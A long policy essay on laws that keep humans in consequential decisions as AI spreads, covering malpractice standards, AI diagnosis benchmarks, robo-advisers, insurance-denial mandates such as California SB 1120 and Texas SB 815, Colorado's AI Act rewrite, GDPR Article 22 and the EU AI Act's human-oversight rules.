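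But some insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from chatbots' mistakes in 2025, and Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance, as Tanner reports. Exclusions will probably become less common as insurers learn how often particular systems fail. A large AI company could also pay claims from its own funds, which a two-doctor practice can't do.

### How avoiding AI could become negligent

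The standard of care can change when technology does. In 1928 a storm off New Jersey sank two coal barges going from Virginia to New York. The tugboats towing them, the T. J. Hooper and the Montrose, had no reliable radios. Lauren Petersen explains in *The T.J. Hooper* that four other tugs in the area had received storm warnings by radio and anchored safely. The operator of the Hooper and the Montrose could argue that carrying a radio was not standard practice in the trade.

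In the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the operator liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices," and that courts must decide what reasonable care requires. In a later case, United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), he expressed the test as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

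B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a doctor in the invented example could cut her error rate from 2% to 1% by spending $5 on an AI check. She would save an expected 0.01 × $10,000 = $100 in harm. By Hand's formula, leaving out the check would be negligent.

Courts have usually protected doctors more than tug operators by treating the profession's ordinary practice as the standard of care, but they can override it. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a guide to later decisions that cite the tugboat case, includes Helling v. Carey (1974). Washington's supreme court found two eye doctors negligent in that case for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, even though their profession did not routinely test people that young. The state's legislature passed a law the next year to restore the professional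 standard, so doctors can lobby against this kind of change as they do against changes to licensing.

Ordinary practice is also changing on its own. Pennic (2026), in *AMA Survey*, reports that 81% of doctors now use AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023. The survey covers many different uses, though, and routine use of AI to write up notes does not make it customary to use AI for diagnosis. The AMA has listed liability for the "non-use" of AI among its concerns in state policy.

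Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that malpractice law will require machine diagnosis once tests show it is better than human diagnosis. Hospitals will then have less reason to pay for a human opinion as well. In radiology, they expected lower pay to slow the change at first, but thought demand for human specialists could eventually "shrink to near zero". They feared that medicine would lose the people able to check the machines, and proposed changing the standard of care to require doctors' meaningful participation.

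A comment published by Equitable Growth disputed this prediction, arguing that doctors can't disappear from diagnosis because people define the diseases and judge afterward whether the machine was right. But checking past diagnoses might take far fewer doctors than making new ones. Berz raises a stronger legal objection in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, arguing that better average results are not enough to create a duty to use AI. In her view, the duty should arise only if institutions have endorsed the system and doctors know enough about it to judge when to rely on it.

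A duty to consult AI is also different from a duty to let it decide. Tug operators had to provide radios, but they still employed captains. In the example, a human-run firm that bought the $5 check would cut its total cost from $320 to $225, and its doctors would still make the decisions.

Human control is at greater risk when the doctor and the software disagree. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor's treatment decision as jurors would. When the AI recommended standard treatment, doctors who followed the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the risk. Real juries hear much more evidence than these participants did, but cautious doctors could still conclude that it is safer to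 agree with the software, which would leave them with their jobs but much less control over treatment decisions.

### Whether AI is already better

Froomkin and colleagues' argument depends on someone showing that AI diagnoses patients better than doctors do. Microsoft published a major test of this in *Science* in October 2026, alongside the announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Microsoft's MAI-DxO system worked through simulated cases.

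*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test, which used 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. For each case, an AI or a doctor received a short description of the patient and could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second AI model held the full case file and revealed a finding only when the participant asked for it. If the participant ordered a test that the original article did not mention, the second model generated a plausible result, so that a missing result would not give away the answer. A third model compared the final diagnosis with the published one.

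EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the new results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases, physicians could use textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
| Very hard cases, physicians had no references | 83% | 22% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

MAI-DxO misdiagnosed 17% of the very hard cases, while physicians with references misdiagnosed 64%. This gap is larger than the one in the invented example, but the figures are not injury rates, because a patient can recover after a wrong diagnosis or be treated badly after a right one. The study also compared the AI with individual physicians instead of the teams of specialists who might handle such cases in a hospital. The very hard cases came from medical journals, which choose cases that are unusual and instructive, so they can't show how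 often the AI would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. Because the AI and the physicians worked separately, a court can't use these scores to determine whether a doctor using the AI would do better or worse than the AI alone.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a separate study, published in Science in April, that included past cases of real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. An OpenAI model also matched and often outperformed doctors in this study. But doctors had already treated these patients, so the study could not show what would have happened if the AI had been in charge. Microsoft plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently.

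A lawyer could already use these results to argue that a doctor with a baffling case should have consulted AI. The results give much less support to a duty to use AI in every routine appointment, and even less to leaving out the doctor.

### Shifting the cost to developers

The AMA's liability brief of October 2026 tries to divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the harm. As Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) summarizes it, developers would answer for what they build, health systems for how they use it, and doctors for the clinical judgment they can meaningfully exercise. In November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations, Bettelheim reports. Hospitals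 and insurers that make doctors use a particular product would be responsible for the errors it causes.

The AMA has a fair point about control, because an AI system might give plausible advice based on incomplete laboratory results, and a doctor may have no way to check what information it used. Hospitals also generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring the systems' performance.

The proposal would raise AI companies' costs and lower doctors', which should help human-run practices compete. It could also weaken human control within those practices. If the law protected a doctor who followed the software but not one who overrode it, doctors would have another reason to follow it. The proposal would also remove one reason a patient might prefer a human doctor, because the doctor would no longer have to answer for some of the worst mistakes.

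The European Union has gone further than the United States in holding developers liable. Its revised product liability directive, due to apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Companies can't use their terms of service to exclude this liability, and they can remain responsible for defects that appear when they update a system or when it continues to learn. If technical complexity makes a defect extremely hard to prove, a court may presume that it exists.

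Doctors in the EU remain subject to national rules on professional liability, which usually require proof of fault. The directive is therefore one of the few laws that could treat AI more strictly than the people it competes with. It also helps human-run clinics, because their injured patients can seek compensation from the developer of a faulty tool. But it is limited to death, injury and damage to personal property or data, so it would not help a client who lost only money through bad legal advice. An AI-run clinic that never supplied its software to anyone else might also argue that it was selling a medical service, not a product. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025.

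### Robo-advisers

A fiduciary duty requires loyalty. Company directors owe one to their company, and investment advisers owe one to their clients. For investment advice, American securities law places the duty on the firm, so it can be met even if software itself cannot be loyal.

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, a firm that registers as an adviser must give careful advice in its clients' best interest and not put its own interests ahead of theirs. Robo-advisers, which use software to choose and manage clients' investments, became popular in the 2010s. In 2017 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates larger advisers, confirmed that the same duties applied to them. The firm should explain how its software works, ask clients enough questions to give suitable advice, and test and monitor the code. It must have a compliance officer, but no human has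 to consider each client's portfolio, so m in the earlier example would be zero.

The SEC enforced these duties in 2022, when Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million over its robo-adviser. Schwab had told clients that it used a disciplined method to set the amount of cash in their portfolios, but not that it profited from this cash or that its own analysis showed they would usually earn less by holding so much. The case shows that a regulator can punish disloyal advice from software without deciding whether software can be loyal. But Schwab only had to stop misleading its clients, which it could have done without giving human advisers a larger role.

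One SEC rule favors firms without human advisers. A new firm that manages little money must normally register with the states, but it may register with the SEC instead if all of its advice comes from software on a website or app. Federal law then overrides most state registration rules. The SEC tightened this exception in 2024, so a firm whose employees also give clients advice no longer qualifies.

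Human advisers kept nearly all of the market anyway. By the mid-2020s, robo-advisers managed roughly $1 trillion in the United States, including services that combine software with human advisers. Advisers registered with the SEC managed more than $140 trillion in 2024, so the robo-advisers' share was under 1%. Their share of households' money was higher, because the $140 trillion includes pension and investment funds, but it was probably only a few percent. The number of personal financial advisers in the country grew from about 250,000 in 2014 to more than 320,000 in 2024. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs both gave up their robo-advisers.

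This happened even though robo-advisers typically charged 0.25% of a client's assets a year while human advisers often charged about 1%, a difference of $1,500 a year on $200,000. The law did little to protect human advisers, so they probably survived because clients wanted to talk to someone about retirement, an inheritance or a falling market. Many of the robo-advisers' customers also had too little money to interest a human adviser. Human-run firms bought similar software too, and at many of them a program now selects the investments while a person talks to the client.

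The robo-advisers of the 2010s mostly used a short questionnaire to choose among a few funds. Unlike them, today's AI systems can discuss a client's divorce, and a firm built around one could use the SEC's exception to register without employing any human advisers.

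## Insurance denials and Colorado's AI law: requiring a person to decide

American investment advisers may let software manage every client's portfolio, but California and Texas have human-decision mandates that bar health insurers from letting software deny claims as medically unnecessary. In 2024, Colorado passed a much broader law that would have let people appeal to a human when AI influenced decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters, but the state rewrote the law before it took effect.

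### How an insurer denies a claim

Health insurers check whether the care they pay for is medically necessary, a process called utilization review. They may do this before, during or after treatment. Typically, staff enter the request into the insurer's system, a nurse screens it, and a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, decides. Former insurance executives told the nonprofit news organization ProPublica that processing a denial can cost a few hundred dollars.

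Software can take over much of this work. It can approve routine claims, summarize a patient's records for the medical director, or compare the diagnosis with a list of accepted treatments and recommend a denial. Few patients object to automated approvals, so the state laws focus on denials.

### What California and Texas require

The California Medical Association sponsored California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (*CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere with*, 2024), which took effect in January 2025. Under the act (California Legislature, *SB-1120 Health care coverage*, 2024), software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do that, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual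 circumstances.

The insurer must also give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial. State officials may inspect the software and fine the insurer for each violation, and a willful violation by a health plan is a crime. But the law sets only maximum times for a decision, normally five business days, or 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious danger. An insurer may decide in seconds if the reviewer can plausibly claim to have considered the file.

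Texas's SB 815 prohibits insurers' reviewers from using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination," meaning a finding that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental. The law still allows software for administrative support and fraud detection. The state's insurance commissioner may audit reviewers' use of automated systems at any time. The law took effect in September 2025 and applies to health plans issued or renewed from January 2026.

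The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* originally stopped insurers only from using AI as the "sole basis" of a denial, so a doctor's signature might have been enough to comply. A later committee draft banned using software "in any way to suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" a denial. The final law dropped most of those verbs. If software recommends a denial and a doctor agrees after reading the file, the insurer can argue that the doctor made the determination. The patient could reply that the software "partly" made it, and a court would have to decide how much influence that word allows.

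Neither law says how long or how deeply a doctor must examine a case. California's does list what the doctor must consider, while SB 815 mainly limits what the software may do. Both leave insurers free to automate most of their other work. An insurer could let software set its premiums, choose its hospitals and run its customer service, and still comply with either law by employing enough doctors to review its denials.

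### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of PXDX, a system that Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had used for more than a decade. PXDX checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which Cigna considered the procedure appropriate. If it was not, the system marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, who could reject a whole batch with an electronic signature. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

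Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors used PXDX to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in those two months. At the average speed, this would have taken her about 40 hours.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for some routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that they had used the system to reject claims quickly, and said the numbers on the company's spreadsheet were denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about those numbers. A review after treatment can't deny that treatment, but a patient who gets an unexpected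 bill may avoid the next test.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of Dopke's denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records did not show an earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

A sign-off like this does little to restrain automation. At $2 a minute for a professional's time, as in the earlier cost example, 1.2 seconds costs four cents. Reviewing all 300,000 Cigna claims at that speed would cost $12,000 and take 100 hours, or two and a half 40-hour weeks for one doctor. If the law required ten minutes for each claim, the reviews would cost $6 million and take 50,000 hours. An insurer would need about 150 doctors working 40 hours a week to finish them in two months.

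Cigna's estimates suggest that requiring a serious review could also change which claims an insurer denies. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list. It expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a full review cost $200, the company would lose $65 on each denial and would do better to keep paying for the test. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed PXDX, told ProPublica that Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. Requiring human time can therefore protect patients from denials that save the insurer money only when reviews cost little, even if it creates few jobs for doctors.

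PXDX also shows why a mandate should not depend on how advanced the software is. PXDX is a list that matches procedures to diagnoses, which is much simpler than a language model. California's law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", and Texas's definition also includes ordinary algorithms, so both laws could apply to a system like PXDX.

### Enforcing a rule about attention

Many states already expected doctors to review medical denials when Cigna introduced PXDX. California required insurers to conduct a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and Dave Jones, the state's former insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that spending seconds on a review was hard to reconcile with that. Maryland's regulator said the system as described raised "red flags". But a former executive said Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea. Regulators could see a doctor's signature on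 each denial, but only leaked spreadsheets showed how fast the doctors were signing.

Cigna members sued the company in California, alleging that it had failed to review their claims properly, The Hospitalist reports. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of that case proceed. In February, another federal judge had allowed breach-of-contract claims against UnitedHealth over software that allegedly cut short payment for nursing care. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that its clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. An insurer can therefore be bound by a promise to use human reviewers, but it can drop that promise from the next year's policies.

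Regulators have not yet penalized an insurer under SB 1120 or SB 815 in any well-known case, and both laws are new. Inspectors could look for violations in insurers' records of how many cases each doctor closes. Dopke's 60,000 denials in a month would have justified an investigation. But an insurer could slow its doctors to a less suspicious speed, such as two minutes a case, without making them think any harder.

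### Patients outside the state laws

More than 60% of American workers with health insurance through their employer are in self-insured plans, in which the employer pays the claims and usually hires an insurance company to process them. A 1974 federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), stops states from regulating these plans as insurance, so SB 1120 and SB 815 generally don't protect their members. Federal rules require a self-insured plan to consult a health professional when it decides an appeal that depends on medical judgment, but not when it first denies a claim.

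Two employees in the same California office building could therefore both have Cigna cards but different rights. A doctor must consider one employee's file before Cigna denies her claim, but software might deny the other's. For simplicity, insurers could have a doctor review every claim before denying it, or they could reserve this more expensive process for patients whom state law entitles to it. The second option saves more money as software gets cheaper.

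Federal rules require Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans for older and disabled people, to have a doctor or other appropriate professional review a medical denial before issuing it. Members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorize care in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to figures in a congressional inquiry that ProPublica reported in May 2023. These figures suggest that many people who never appealed would have won. They don't show that 80% of all the denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

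### Colorado's original act

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It covered decisions about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services, and set penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026). Companies that built or used AI for these decisions had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", such as a hiring program unfairly rejecting older applicants.

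A company using such a system also had to run a risk-management program and assess the system's effects every year. It had to tell people it was using AI, explain decisions that went against them and let them correct their data. Someone who lost a job or loan because of such a decision could appeal and, if technically feasible, have a human review it.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act while complaining that it created a "complex compliance regime". Technology companies and other businesses pushed hard for changes, and the state's leaders largely agreed with them. In its later lawsuit against the act, Elon Musk's AI company xAI (2026) quoted Attorney General Philip Weiser as calling it "really problematic". Legislators failed to agree on a revision in a special session in August 2025 and only postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026. They disagreed partly over whether the company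 that developed an AI or the company that used it should pay when it discriminates.

On March 17, 2026, a working group that Polis had convened published a replacement. xAI sued three weeks later, arguing that the original act violated its freedom of speech and other constitutional rights. The US Justice Department joined the case on April 24. It alleged that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

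Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement, and a court approved the pause on April 27. The pause also covered any law that replaced the act that session and would last until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's next request for an injunction, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains.

Legislators introduced the replacement bill on May 1 and gave it final approval on May 12. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed it on May 14. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the original was "pretty aggressive".

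The lawsuit probably did more to speed up the rewrite than to cause it, because Polis had wanted changes for two years and his working group had finished its draft before xAI sued. xAI has done worse against states that defended their laws. In March 2026 it failed to block a California law on disclosing training data (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). In September a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI that creates fake nude images (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

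### What the rewrite removed and kept

The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, although xAI's case could delay it.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Required | Removed, but older discrimination laws still apply |
| Risk-management program and yearly assessments | Required | Removed |
| Notice that software will influence a decision | Required | Kept |
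| Explanation of an unfavorable decision | Required | Kept, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Required | Kept |
| Review by a human | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Decisions about legal services | Covered | No longer listed |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines human review much better than either insurance law. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and the training to judge it. The reviewer must also consider relevant primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the software's output, and "not default to the system output". A doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds could not meet these requirements.

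But the same law exempts most health insurers. Insurers count as compliant if they are subject to an existing Colorado law on algorithms and consumer data. The law separately exempts organizations covered by federal health privacy law, including health plans, except when they make employment decisions. As a result, the definition of review that PXDX would most clearly fail probably does not apply to the kind of denial PXDX produced.

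The change from "technically feasible" to "commercially reasonable" matters more as AI improves. A person can nearly always reread a loan application, so the old wording left companies few excuses for not offering human review. Under the new wording, a company can argue that review costs too much. If software decides a case for $5 and a 20-minute review costs $40, an AI-run lender could argue that reviews would ruin its business model. A human-run lender, which already employs people to make these decisions, would find that harder to argue. The attorney general's rules could prevent this perverse result by requiring the cost of a review to be weighed against what the applicant stands to lose.

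A right to human review on request also takes much less human time than a rule requiring review of every denial. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. If the same share of rejected applicants in Colorado asked for a review, and a proper review took 20 minutes, the company would spend an average of one minute per rejection. PBS News Hour cites federal data showing that customers appealed only about 0.2% of more than 49 million health insurance denials in 2021. At that rate, the average would be 2.4 seconds, twice as long as Cigna's doctors took. The few who ask might get a serious hearing, but the law would barely affect the cost of running the company with AI.

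Enforcement is also likely to be modest. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 additional full-time employees.

The law gives companies a small reason to keep people in charge. If software does not materially influence a decision, the company avoids the notices, explanations and reviews. But a human-run bank that uses a credit score from a machine-learning model has the same duties as an AI-run one. The law also voids clauses that indemnify a developer or user of AI for its own discrimination, which helps small human-run firms that buy from large developers.

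### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The Trump administration also opposed Colorado's original act. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws he considered burdensome, and it singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the order directed federal agencies to pressure the states. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws.

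Attorney General Pam Bondi created an AI Litigation Task Force the next month. Its "sole responsibility shall be to challenge state AI laws" that conflict with the administration's policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The Commerce Department had until March 11 to publish an evaluation of state laws and refer "onerous" ones to the task force, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In the Colorado case, the federal government tried for the first time to invalidate a state AI law under the order, the National Law Review reports.

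Colorado's rewrite of the law dropped the discrimination rules that the Justice Department had objected to and kept a weaker right to human review. The federal criticism continued. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that a new federal proposal in July cited the Colorado law two months after its repeal.

Only Congress could override state AI laws in general, and it has been reluctant to do so. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it again asked Congress to override burdensome state laws, and to stop states from unduly restricting the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. Human-decision mandates could be vulnerable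 to such a rule, because they forbid software to make decisions that a person may lawfully make, such as a doctor's decision to deny a claim.

Insurance mandates may be harder for Congress to override than a general AI law like Colorado's. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute ordinarily displaces state insurance regulation only if it specifically relates to insurance. Congress could pass such a statute, but its members would have to vote openly to let software deny their constituents' medical claims. Members of both parties would probably oppose it, since Texas's Republican-controlled legislature passed SB 815 by 30 to 0 in the Senate and 116 to 13 in the House.

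### Campaign money and the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors have also tried to change who writes these laws. Leading the Future, a political action committee with money from Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025. It favors a national framework over separate state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. These sums are contributions from early in the campaign, not either group's total spending by election day.

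Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's groups did poorly in November despite their larger budget, while groups favoring AI safety did well. It also found little sign that the issue of AI decided votes outside some local races, so the results may owe more to a strong year for Democrats than to either side's advertising.

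Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. This makes it harder for the administration to override state laws without replacing them with strong federal rules. But a federal law guaranteeing human review, which could also cover self-insured plans, would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to overcome his veto.

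## Human decisions in public agencies

A bank that must have a person decide every loan can lose borrowers to a faster lender, but people claiming benefits can't go to a rival benefits office. An agency can therefore keep expensive human decision-makers for decades without going out of business, so the selection argument applies to it only indirectly. Governments still have several reasons to replace officials with software.

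Saving money is one reason governments digitize public services. In January 2025 the British government estimated that full digitization could save £45 billion a year. Governments also care how they compare with other countries. The United Nations ranks countries by their digital services, and ministers don't like to fall in the ranking.

Outsourcing exposes public agencies' work to some of the competition that agencies otherwise escape. In Australia, private firms set most job seekers' compulsory tasks and make some of the decisions about whether they had a valid reason for missing one, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). These firms can lose their next contract to a cheaper bidder that uses more software.

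Backlogs may be the most immediate pressure. Suppose an office receives 100,000 applications a year and has 50 officials who each work 100,000 minutes, which allows 50 minutes per application. If the law requires 60 minutes, the officials can decide only about 83,000 applications a year, and the backlog grows by nearly 17,000 annually. A private firm could raise its prices, but the government has to hire ten more officials, change the law, or tolerate reviews that are shorter than the law requires.

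### Article 22 and the credit score

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both public agencies and companies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit or an online loan application would normally have such an effect.

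There are three exceptions. An organization may let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. The organization must then protect the person's rights, including the rights to ask for a human to intervene and to contest the decision.

The second exception matters most for agencies because their own governments can pass the law that authorizes the software. Germany's administrative procedure act, for instance, lets an agency fully automate a decision if a statute permits it and the decision involves no discretion. Software may therefore apply a fixed formula, but it may not decide whether an unusual case deserves leniency.

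The word "solely" leaves another gap, because an agency could add an official who approves whatever the software recommends. The most important judgment on this is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains that the case was the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

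The CJEU disagreed and held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would escape Article 22, and OQ could not get an explanation from the bank either, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

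A company that sells fraud scores to a benefits agency could therefore be covered even though an official signs every refusal. But the CJEU did not specify how much an official must contribute before a score stops being decisive. An official who studied every file would still agree with a very accurate score nearly every time, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether the review was careful. The court also did not require a person to make the decision. It left the German court to determine whether national law authorized SCHUFA's scoring.

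### Canada, the United States and the AI Act

Canada's federal government has a clearer rule for the most serious decisions. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, requires a department to complete a questionnaire that assigns its system to one of four impact levels. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels, where the effects are difficult or impossible to reverse.

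The department answers the questionnaire about its own system, so it can underestimate the impact. The directive is also an administrative policy and not a statute, so the government can weaken it without a vote in Parliament. Some Canadian automation resembles what American states allow insurers to do. The immigration department has used software to find straightforward visa applicants eligible, while leaving refusals to officers.

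In the United States, a 1998 law defines an "inherently governmental" function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. Examples include setting an agency's policy, awarding contracts and commanding troops. Guidance from 2011 lets contractors help with such work if officials keep meaningful oversight and the final say.

These rules restrict outsourcing and were not written with software in mind. They would make it hard for a company to take over a federal benefits office and run it with AI. But if the agency bought the same software and had an official approve its output, it could argue that a federal employee was still performing the function. The rules therefore protect the agency's position much better than its officials' control over decisions.

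Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many that agencies use to assess benefit claims, examine asylum applications or help the police. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice too readily. Another article requires the agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

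But Article 14 does not generally require a person to decide each case. One official could supervise software that handles thousands of claims a day, stepping in only when something looks wrong. The act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt the police and border authorities.

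### What governments have loosened

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. British organizations may now let software alone make most decisions with significant effects on people, if they tell those people and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive information, such as health or ethnicity.

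The British act improves the definition of a solely automated decision. It covers decisions with no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature should not be enough to avoid the safeguards. But an organization that admits to full automation now has far more freedom than before. For most decisions, it needs a person only when someone complains. As with Colorado's right to review on request, this takes very little human time if few people ask.

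The EU has postponed its own oversight rules. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved the change in June, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the delay took effect in July. Duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 if the AI is part of a product that other safety laws cover, such as a medical device.

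Although this is only a delay, an agency could use the extra time to dismiss experienced caseworkers and build its procedures around software, which would make human oversight much harder to restore. The original act had already given public authorities until August 2030 to bring many of their existing systems into compliance.

Article 22 itself is still in place, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights group EDRi warned in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the change could make it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), asked lawmakers to clarify the proposal. They wanted to keep the prohibition that the CJEU had recognized, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint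 Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

EDRi found that a Council draft from February 2026 dropped the change to Article 22. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October, but that talks can't begin until the European Parliament has one too. KIberblick expects Parliament to have its position in February 2027. Article 22 therefore still has its original wording.

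### Whether the reviewers really decide

In his 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 such policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some emphasized that officials could overrule the software, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm by creating a false sense of security, because an agency can justify adopting a bad algorithm by saying an official will check it, then blame the official when it goes wrong.

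From 2014, Poland's job centers used a computer profile to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. This may be partly because the profile was usually reasonable, but clerks reportedly also lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives similar reasons why people may approve a computer's recommendation without much thought. They often lack the time, context or skill to judge it, and following it can also reduce their own responsibility. These reasons may also explain insurers' rapid sign-offs.

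Several experiments have tested how people respond to automated advice:

| Experiment | Who took part | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) | 1,345 Dutch civil servants in the last of three studies | Judged teachers' contracts with advice from an algorithm or a human expert | They did not defer more to the algorithm |
| European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) | 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany | Made hiring or lending decisions with a fair or a discriminatory AI | They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one |
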